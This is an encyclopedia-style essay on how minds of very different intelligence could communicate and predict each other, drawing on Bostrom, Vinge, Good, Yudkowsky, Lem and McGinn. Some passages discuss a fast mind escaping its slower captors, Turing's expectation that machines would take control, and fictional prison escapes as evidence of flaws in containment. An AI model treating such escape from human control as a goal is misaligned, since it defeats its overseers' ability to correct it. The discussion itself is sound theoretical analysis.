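# Communication and Social Order Among Minds of Very Different Intelligence, in Science Fiction and Theory

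## How minds can differ in intelligence

Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and science fiction writers have all asked what minds of very different intelligence could say to each other if they shared a world, and which of them would decide matters that affect both. People know mild versions of this problem from living with small children and dogs. The versions that have drawn the most attention are hypothetical, and involve an alien, an altered human or a machine that exceeds an adult human in intelligence by as much as the adult exceeds a dog.

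Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many fields. In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) proposes that, of two agents with the same goal and information, the more intelligent is the one that reaches the goal using fewer resources, such as energy. This test applies to people, animals and machines, but it covers only one goal at a time, and a mind may be good at chess and bad at consoling a friend. A capability gap between two minds is therefore a difference in the range of problems they can solve and in how hard those problems are. The "stronger mind" is the more intelligent party in a given relation, and the "weaker mind" is the less intelligent one. Neither term implies anything about worth, and the same person can be the stronger mind compared with a dog and the weaker mind compared with a machine.

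### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of exceeding human intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or becomes better organised. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the things humans already do.

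Ten people cannot always replace one person who thinks ten times as fast, even though both provide the same amount of thinking per hour. A group can share out only a task that splits into parts, its members lose time telling each other what they have found, and no single member gets any faster. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one. Organisations can also be slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a large chain of shops, an employee can react at once, but the chain as a whole contributes only the procedures it worked out months or years before.

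People disagree about how much extra minds add. A commenter under the guide claims to have counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames the way science is organised, while other readers reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count is weak evidence because the commenter had not published it, but under either explanation, a thousand times as many researchers would make fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

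In the earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He reserved the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A collective may solve problems that no individual can and still be unable to answer a question as a single speaker would.

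In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that works like a human's but runs much faster, which is Bostrom's speed form. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind whose thinking is superior in kind to a human's, which is close to Bostrom's quality form. Vinge admitted it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

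The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) gives a small example of a difference in kind in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position of the Rubik's cube, never more than 20 moves, but the solutions form a huge lookup table with little structure for a person to learn. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, and their methods fit in a short booklet because they pass through intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Griffiths argues that people break problems into such subgoals because a single brain can do so little computation. A system with enough computation can plan all the way to the end, and he thinks this is why some Go experts found the play of AI systems alien. If he is right, differences in speed and quality are not sharply separate, since a large enough increase in computation changes the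 form of the solution as well as the time it takes.

### The dog mind at high speed

Vinge argued for the distinction with a thought experiment. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, with the dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and he expected the reader to answer no. Bostrom (2003), in a set of answers to common questions about transhumanism, agrees that no amount of acceleration would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human intellect. By analogy, he suggests, there might be kinds of intelligence that a human brain could not reach at any speed.

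The argument's two premises are that a dog that thinks faster is still a dog, and that humans stand to some possible minds as dogs stand to humans. The example of the fast dog does not support the second premise, because humans may have crossed some threshold that dogs have not.

Bostrom had himself attacked the first premise in *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a lighthearted message to a mailing list. In his thought experiment, trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. The dogs receive input as coloured lights and give output by pushing with a paw. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into a very large computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the simple instructions written on it. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and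 any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical computation, as is usually assumed, the virtual dogs could simulate the brain of a human genius.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that the answer depends on the definition of intelligence. The fast brain is superintelligent if intelligence means operations per second, but not if it means what he called smartness.

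The poodle example shows that a system built out of dogs could produce a genius's results, but no poodle in it would have the genius's insight, and somebody other than a dog had to write the program. Humans are better placed because they can read the program and might be able to write it. Bostrom acknowledged in his 2003 answers that a human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that a computer can, so the boundary between the weak and strong forms may not be clear-cut. But a human with pen and paper might complete a proof of this kind without understanding what it was about.

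### Conversation at different speeds

If two minds differ only in speed, the time each experiences during a conversation is the outside time multiplied by its speed factor.

| Speed relative to a human | One outside second lasts | A ten-second sentence lasts | One outside hour lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 14 months |
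| 1,000,000 times | 12 days | 116 days | 114 years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a well-known illustration from Bostrom's book. A mind running at ten thousand times human speed watches a friend drop a teacup and sees it fall towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so the figure should be nearer an hour and a quarter.) In the same passage, a mind running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

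These factors of a thousand and a million are best read as illustrations, because they come from hardware and not from any known mind. *Superintelligence 5* states that the components of digital machines are ten million times faster than neurons. But a machine built from them would think no faster than a person if each of its thoughts took ten million times as many successive steps.

A fast mind seems to a slower one to answer any question at once, however hard. The fast mind has to wait for the slower one, but it can do other things in the meantime. In Bostrom's example, a fast mind watching a teacup fall has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience nearly four months during a ten-second question. By the end, it may have lost interest in the subject, which may not even exist any more. Distance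 would cause similar delays between fast minds, because light takes time to travel.

Speed also affects who decides. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argues that over a period of years the prisoner would surely find a way out. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the masters' time, and if the masters broke off for an hour to confer, the prisoner would have another 114 years to plan. Vinge assumes that some way out exists and that thought alone can find it. His argument does establish that the slower party cannot usefully respond move by move. Like the chain of shops, it has to settle its rules and locks beforehand.

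### How much a mind can say

Bandwidth is the amount of information that a channel can carry in a given time, and for human speech it is small. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts in their own languages. They counted syllables per second and multiplied by the average information per syllable, measured in bits, which they estimated from collections of written text in each language. A syllable carries one bit if the listener effectively has two possibilities to guess between, and five bits if there are 32, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*.

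Syllables in the sample ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese, but speakers of the denser languages spoke more slowly, and the information rate averaged 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. Coupé and colleagues suggest that human biology sets the limit, through what speakers can plan and listeners can follow. Their speakers were reading aloud, and the measure covers only how unpredictable the syllables are, not tone, gesture or the value of the ideas. The figure is still a good guide to the order of magnitude. An hour of talk at that rate carries about 140,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. A listener who thought a thousand times as fast as a human would receive one bit every 26 subjective seconds.

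Lawrence divides a mind's computing power by its communication bandwidth and calls the result its embodiment factor. For a desktop computer, he assumes ten billion operations a second and a connection of a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a human, he assumes 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and about a hundred bits a second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup>. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle-width tyres.

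The human figure is uncertain because it rests on an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. Bostrom's 1998 paper reports a far lower estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That would bring the factor down to 10<sup>12</sup>, but people could still express only a minute fraction of what goes on in their heads.

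Lawrence suggests that people manage to communicate because each person carries a model of the others. In his example, someone comes home to a silent partner whose mother is seriously ill, and goes to make the partner's favourite hot drink. The partner hears the kettle and bursts into tears, because she now knows that the other knows. Hardly any information has passed between them. This works because the two are alike and know each other well, and a person facing a much more intelligent mind could not count on either condition.

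Machines have less need of such economy. Griffiths notes that what one system learns can be copied directly to another, which is impossible with human brains. In a society of humans and machines, the machines might therefore pass whole skills to one another but only words to people. Making the machines more intelligent would not let people take in information any faster.

### The intelligence explosion

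Most of the hypothetical cases assume that the gap in intelligence already exists. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), is the best-known account of how one might open. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

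The idea had forerunners. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser also writes that Good sketched the intelligence explosion in 1959.

Good's reasoning also requires that each improvement help in finding the next by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Whether the process would run, and how fast, depends on that balance, and opinions differ widely. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no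 more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

### The theme in science fiction

Fiction writers reached these questions before theorists did. Matthews (2023) observes in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* that many of these writers regard their stories as thought experiments. They can work out an arrangement between unequal minds in far more detail than is usual in an argument, but they also decide how the experiment turns out.

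J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is an early novel about a child of superhuman intellect. Olaf Stapledon took up the theme in *Odd John* (1935), *Star Maker* (1937) and *Sirius* (1944), which is about a dog with human intelligence. Matthews notes that Stanisław Lem's aliens are so unlike humans that communication in any familiar sense is impossible. *Solaris* (1961) is the best-known example. In Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), a machine gives lectures.

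In Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) and Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962), linking a brain to a computer makes the brain more intelligent. Vinge paired the two stories in his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005). His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is about whole populations of unequal minds. In a 1993 essay, he reported that authors who tried to extrapolate honestly had begun to meet "an opaque wall across the future". Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), nonetheless depict a society beyond that wall, where humans live among machines far more intelligent than they are. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a nonfiction forecast that applies ordinary economics to a society of copied human minds running at many different speeds.

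## Predicting a mind more intelligent than one's own

An author who puts a superhuman mind into a story has to invent its thoughts with a human brain. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* states that "a fictional character can think no thought that the author cannot." A novelist can report that a character has proved a famous conjecture, but cannot print the proof unless somebody has already found it.

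Authors can stretch this limit because they have more time than their characters. According to *Vinge's Law*, the science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. A detective novelist also knows who the murderer is before planting the first clue. Yudkowsky comments that such tricks can make a character seem somewhat more intelligent than the author's own input, but the author must always put something in. These tricks suit weak superhumanity, where the character thinks human thoughts quickly. If strong superhumanity involves thoughts that no human can have, more time will not let an author think of them.

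### Campbell's refusal

Vinge ran into the problem at the start of his career. In 1962, as a senior in high school, he wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (excerpted by Barnes & Noble), he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about experiments on a chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee's story first and planned to write the "important" one, with a human hero, once he was famous.

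John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published the chimpanzee story in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". Its hero, Norman, has roughly human intelligence and access to an enormous store of government files. He can call up the flying instructions for a light aircraft, but irrelevant facts keep flooding in, and he crashes soon after take-off. Norman knows far more than his author did but is no more intelligent, so a human could write him.

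Vinge never wrote the sequel. In a later note, which *Vinge's Law* quotes, he recalled that he once tried "something similar" and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's wording suggests that this was a separate story, though later writers often say Campbell rejected the sequel itself.

Campbell may not have meant to state a law of literature. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web page from 2005, suggests he may only have meant that Vinge could not sell him the story. James Wallace Harris (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, finds the refusal odd because Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories about superhuman intelligence. Harris thinks an author can describe such a mind by what it perceives and does, just as writers described space travel before anyone had been to space. This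 works for the modest improvements Harris has in mind, such as needing less sleep or learning languages faster, but it helps less when a character has to out-think a room full of clever people on the page.

### The argument that the future becomes unpredictable

Vinge turned this problem for writers into a claim about history. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science fiction writers had once been able to set superhuman civilisations millions of years in the future, but had since met an "opaque wall" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. Even empires confined to the solar system seemed to belong to a posthuman era. Vinge regretted this. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he liked stories on that scale, but that neither he nor his audience was posthuman.

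The argument behind the wall can be set out in four steps:

1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than humans.
2. Those minds will make the decisions that shape later events.
3. A weaker mind cannot predict the decisions of a stronger one.
4. Humans therefore cannot predict events after such minds appear.

The forecast that more intelligent minds will appear could be wrong, and even if they do appear, they might stay too few or too closely confined to shape events. Vinge relied mainly on comparisons with animals to argue that people cannot predict what would happen after such minds arrive. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and he told Reason magazine that events after their arrival are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

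Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. People often predict an event without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A passenger who cannot predict the taxi driver's turns still expects to reach the station. The argument also needs the premise that everything people want to know about the future depends on the details of the stronger minds' decisions.

Vinge was also inconsistent about how much would become unpredictable. In the mailing-list debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable", but in his slides (Vinge, 2005) he again made the weaker claim, "less knowable". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it allows a good deal of successful prediction.

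### What an insect can predict

In the 1998 debate, people argued that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, so humans would understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about humans. Hal Finney replied that insects probably do not understand anything at all, so their failure to understand humans in particular proves little. A fair comparison has to use something that insects can do.

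Insects have a model of the world in the sense that evolution has built them to respond to it correctly. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Finney asked whether this model predicts human behaviour as well as it predicts everything else, at the level of detail the insect uses, and thought it did reasonably well. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, since some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better, living off people without any idea what people are doing. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, even if they could not understand most posthuman thought.

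His examples are all species that did well, so they would not include an insect that human activity had wiped out. Natural selection also fitted the butterfly's instincts to dangers that its ancestors survived. Flying away from large animals does not protect it from a farmer who sprays the field or ploughs up the meadow. The insect's model is least reliable when humans do something new, and one would expect a stronger mind to do new things.

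Insects may also have an easier task than humans would. Finney counts a model as successful if it predicts what the insect cares about, and an insect cares about little beyond food, danger and reproduction. People would want to predict whether they would keep their property, freedom and say in public affairs, which is harder than predicting whether a large animal will approach. But people can reason about kinds of behaviour they have never met. Finney mentions arguments from the general principles of selection and evolution, which no insect can use.

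Harris uses dogs as his example instead. A dog cannot make sense of a person reading a book, but Harris is sure that it understands a great deal about people, and it may notice things about them that they have missed. Unlike Finney's butterfly, a dog learns about particular people within its own lifetime, though those people's habits stay much the same from day to day.

### Chess and Vingean uncertainty

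Yudkowsky developed Vinge's problem into a more exact account of what a weaker mind can and cannot foresee. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers were weaker players than their machine, so they could not have foreseen its moves unaided, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that name for the resulting state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a mind's actions and more sure of the outcome as that mind's intelligence grows.

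The Elo system, which rates chess players by their past results, puts numbers on the second half of this. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 400 points raises it to about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points to about 0.99, so over a hundred games the weaker player can expect to collect about one point. The moves remain obscure. Suppose a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which would be impressive. The chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion.

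A spectator can forecast the result of a chess game without building that forecast up from forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. In each position, the spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players. But the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for reasons that the spectator's probabilities do not capture.

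The spectator should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves by the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that the spectator missed, and its opponent should now expect to do worse. The same move by RandomBlue in the same position is probably a blunder. The weaker mind's judgement of the move depends almost entirely on what it already believes about the player.

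Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim about moves to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an adult knows the best reply to every move, so a superhuman player cannot surprise the adult with a better one. A reader of the page objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle is about what a mind can predict with its own resources in the time available, and it allows exceptions for obvious moves, such as recapturing a queen.

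One can predict the result only if one knows what the stronger mind is trying to achieve. If Deep Blue's operators had secretly set it to lose, or to keep a nervous visitor in the game for as long as possible, its strength would give no reason to expect a win. Arbital suggests that people could infer an agent's goal from the outcomes it has brought about before, if a short description covers those outcomes. This helps only if the possible goals would have led to different outcomes. For example, a machine that wants to win and a machine that wants to please an owner who likes winning would produce the same outcomes for years.

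Arbital adds that some predictions can be made without knowing a mind's final goal. Someone who found a vast alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. People living beside the builders might find it more useful to know that the builders wanted energy than to know why.

Knowing a stronger mind's goal is not enough to predict that it will succeed if intelligence can do little to affect the result. A grandmaster with only a king left cannot checkmate an opponent, and thinking harder does not improve the odds in a fair lottery. If two stronger minds of equal ability want incompatible things, a weaker observer cannot tell which will succeed. Chess ratings come from a long record of results under fixed rules. A new kind of mind acting in the world at large would have no rating, and it might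 use means that the observer did not know existed.

Finney's insects and Yudkowsky's spectator both predict the general outcome but not the methods that will produce it. Such a prediction may be of little use to the weaker party, since a chess player can be certain of losing to Deep Blue without knowing how to avoid it.

### How writers get round the limit

Vinge concluded from Campbell's letter that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. His examples were Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom* and Campbell's story "The Idealists". He added that a writer could wait until the character was senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* did. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers return to an Earth from which almost everyone has vanished, and must guess what happened from what is left.

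Another solution is to have the superintelligent character die early. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang observes that Beresford's child genius dies before he can do much, and that later authors often copied this strategy. The superhumans in Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" and John Taine's *Seeds of Life* plan to conquer humankind but die or revert to a lower form first. The hero of Stapledon's *Odd John* lasts longer, and meets other superhumans who have had little effect on the world because they prefer to hide. When the world's nations see his community as a threat, its members choose to die instead of fighting.

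Some authors put an ordinary person between the stronger mind and the reader. Unnamed journalists narrate both Beresford's novel and Stapledon's, so the reader learns only what a journalist could grasp. Thomas M. Disch's *Camp Concentration* is written as a poet's journal. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) recounts that a prison brings the poet in to observe inmates whom a drug has made geniuses, and later gives him the drug too. A lecture can limit what the reader learns in a similar way. In Lem's *Golem XIV*, the machine addresses humans and so has a reason to simplify, and Lem had to write only what it would tell people, not what it would think in private.

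In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation gives Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, a near-superhuman intellect, which he then loses, so Keyes needed to depict the peak only briefly. Vinge preferred devices that affect whole societies. He told Blaschke that a huge disaster can push technology back to a level an author can describe, and that the Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, regions of the galaxy that limit how far progress can go, let him adjust that limit.

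Because of these devices, the fates of superhuman characters in fiction mostly reflect what human authors are able to write. Counting those fates could mislead a reader into concluding that superhuman minds usually die young, lose their powers or keep to themselves.

### What a story can show

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against generalising from fictional evidence, or treating the events of a story as if somebody had observed them. People who hear about the risks of AI often reply by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, either to agree or to scoff. Writers chose the events in these films to hold an audience, so the events are not evidence about the future.

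A story also has to pick one outcome where a forecaster would give a range. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to be true as a whole. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. Reading more stories does not solve this, because authors borrow from one another. Chiang notes that the narrator of *Odd John* refers to Beresford's hero as a real historical person.

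Fiction can still show that an arrangement is conceivable, or that an argument has a gap. In Keyes's novel, Charlie Gordon at his peak corrects the professor in charge of his treatment by citing an Indian journal that no one else present has read, and decides that the experts are frauds. Because nothing in the scene is contradictory, an argument that scholars would welcome a person who became much more intelligent needs another premise, perhaps that people with superior minds are patient with everyone else. The novel provides no evidence of how often they would be patient.

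An author's limits matter most in stories about controlling a mind more intelligent than the author's. If the more intelligent character escapes from a prison by a trick that would really work, the author has found a flaw that such a mind could presumably find too. If the character looks for a way out and fails, the reader learns only that the author could not think of one.

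## Whether some thoughts lie beyond a weaker mind

A weaker mind that cannot predict a stronger one's choices might still understand them afterwards. Few chess players would find a grandmaster's queen sacrifice, but many can follow it once the grandmaster shows them the checkmate it leads to. A stronger mind may not be able to explain all its thoughts this way, however patient both sides are.

An explanation can fail for three reasons, which people often confuse. First, the weaker mind may be unable to form one of the concepts, which philosophers call cognitive closure. Nothing anyone tells it will then help, just as someone blind from birth can study optics for years without learning what it is like to see red. Second, the thought may have an equivalent in the weaker mind's language that is too long for it to take in, which is practical untranslatability. Third, the weaker mind may follow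 every step and still fail to grasp the whole, like a student who has checked each line of a proof but cannot say why the theorem is true. More time helps with the second problem, and a good outline helps with the third.

### Lem's metalangs

Stanisław Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, translated into English by Marc E. Heine, collects introductions to books that do not exist. It includes sample pages from an encyclopedia of the future that computers have supposedly compiled by forecasting. One entry, on "prognolinguistics", the forecasting of languages, describes a series of ever higher languages. The languages people speak now are "zerolang". Above them come metalang 1, metalang 2 and so on, and nobody in the book knows whether the series ends.

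A language moves up this ladder when single words replace whole sentences. Lem's real example is "drive-in", which replaces a 27-word definition. In an invented example, "to wonderstand" replaces a long statement about a ministry that has to base its policy towards distant planets on simulations because it cannot know what is happening there now. In metalang 2, the whole encyclopedia entry of several hundred words becomes "The best in n-dighunk begins to creep into n-t-synclusdoche."

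According to the entry, every metalang sentence has an equivalent in zerolang, though it may be very long. A machine called Golem mostly uses metalang 3, and one of its sentences would take 135 years to say in a human language, give or take four years. A speaker who slept eight hours a night would need two centuries to finish. Since human speech averages about 39 bits a second, the translation would contain about 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, or 21 gigabytes.

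Golem's own sentence has only about 20 syllables. A listener who could distinguish 8,000 syllables would receive about 13 bits from each, or 260 bits in total, so the other 21 gigabytes must already be in the listener's memory. A short word works like a catalogue number, which is useful only to someone who has the catalogue. Golem can be brief because it already has the concepts. A human who lacks them could learn to pronounce the sentence without getting any closer to understanding it.

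Lem's fictional mathematician Vroedel traces the gaps between metalangs to a vicious circle. To replace a long definition with a short term, one must first understand the thing defined. If the only way to understand it is to hear the definition, and that takes longer than a lifetime, nobody can coin the term.

Golem has the same limitation, but at a higher level. It has found eighteen higher levels within its reach and inferred that five more exist, but it lacks the capacity even to model those five. Some metalangs might need more matter than the universe contains, and the entry leaves open in what sense these exist.

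Another entry, on a paradox of Golem's, seems to describe closure. Most of the paradox is "fundamentally untranslatable" into any human language or any mathematical or logical notation. Vroedel thinks it is a paradox only to humans. The entry contradicts the one on languages, according to which any gap can in principle be crossed. The sample pages are a parody and Lem may have intended the contradiction, but philosophers have seriously defended both positions.

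### The argument for closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic, and monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are.

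McGinn's general argument is that nothing guarantees that humans can grasp every true theory, because human minds are biological products with particular powers and blind spots, and what exists does not depend on what humans can conceive. He credits this picture of the mind to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not.

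The argument so far shows only that humans might be closed to something. McGinn's example of something they are actually closed to is how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. The senses reveal the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain consciousness. Scientists can go beyond what they observe, but McGinn argues that they introduce only the concepts they need to explain their physical observations, which do not include consciousness. If people have no other way of forming the right concept, they will never have it.

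McGinn adds that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. On this account, closure depends on how a mind forms concepts rather than on its intelligence. A mind far stronger than a human's might be closed to the same property, while a weaker mind of another design might be able to grasp it, just as a bat knows what echolocation feels like though no human does.

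The evidence for closure in any particular case is weak. McGinn mentions that John Locke thought people would never understand what makes matter solid, and concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Fodor, reviewing McGinn's work in *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind* in the London Review of Books, described pessimists as generalising from a record of failure, and optimists as remembering that problems that looked hopeless have been solved when somebody had a good idea.

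Fodor also doubted whether an explanation that only God could understand differs from no explanation at all, since people only have a notion of explanation for people. McGinn suggests an answer when he imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of its sense impressions, as David Hume thought human ideas were. This mind could never think of atoms, although atoms explain much of what it sees. Humans can state that explanation, so at least in this case, an explanation that a mind cannot understand differs from no explanation at all.

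### Explanations with too many parts

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, for some of an advanced AI's decisions, no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation. In his example, a neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or reject mortgage applications. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. Listing all hundred facts along with the network's internal weights would make the explanation accurate, but people would learn nothing from it.

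Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. He holds that a useful explanation must be shorter than the model that made the decision, without losing anything relevant. There are 2<sup>N</sup> sequences of N bits but only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless method can shorten them all. This is correct, but it does not show that any decision people care about is among those that cannot be shortened. The requirement of complete accuracy is also strict. An engineer who says that a bridge fell because a bolt sheared may have explained the collapse, even though the explanation leaves out almost everything about the bridge.

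He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, and so cannot fully understand a mind that has many more. His conclusion would follow if understanding a thing required a separate mental state for each of its states, but people understand counting without having one for every number. The physicist David Deutsch gives a similar example in *The Fabric of Reality*. No astronomer could memorise all the observations of the planets, but many understand the planets' motions, because one fairly simple theory covers an infinity of facts.

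Another of Yampolskiy's arguments uses Gödel's theorem that some mathematical truths cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. If an explanation is like a proof, some decisions have no explanation. But a stronger mind working from the same axioms could not prove those truths either, so the theorem does not distinguish stronger minds from weaker ones.

Yampolskiy concedes that humans and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class of computing device if both had infinite time. He contrasts a person, who holds about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that could hold a trillion. This concession changes his claim from humans lacking the concepts to humans having too much to take in. Lem makes the same claim, and it is easier to defend.

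### The universality claim

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch rejects this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). If brains fall short only in speed and memory, he argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they fall short in a way that no automation could remedy, he thinks the claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation.

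The second half of this reply requires Deutsch to assume that a mind able to explain anything can in time form every explanation, which is the universality claim itself. McGinn holds that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans cannot form. He denies that having some concepts makes all of them available, and cites the concept of a bat's experience, which is simple but out of human reach. A defender of universality could answer that knowing what an experience feels like is different from explaining it.

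The science fiction writer Greg Egan suspects that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", people could come to grips with whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he argues from the theory of computation that any computer with a few basic operations can run every calculation that any other computer can. His 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar.

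Readers criticized the comparison in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One of them pointed out that running a program is not the same as understanding it, which Bostrom's simulated poodles also illustrate. Egan's argument must therefore assume that minds share a set of tools for understanding as well as for calculating, and the theory of computation does not establish this.

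Memory is another difficulty. A critic commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so there is a limit to the theories a finite mind can entertain. Egan's notebook raises that limit, but the reader still has to bring its contents into a small working memory a little at a time. A commenter on his interview makes this objection, arguing that a mind must model many things at once to grasp complex relationships.

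A mind could not confirm its own universality either. A comment under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people could not offer a thought they are unable to think as a counterexample. McGinn's Humean mind might still detect a limit, because it might notice that the physical world needed explaining and remain puzzled for ever. Lasting puzzlement would then be a sign of closure, though people also eventually solve some problems that have puzzled them for a long time.

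Evolution gives us reason not to assume universality, but not to reject it. *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, an article in Scientific American, objects that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people can do algebra, which natural selection did not design them for either.

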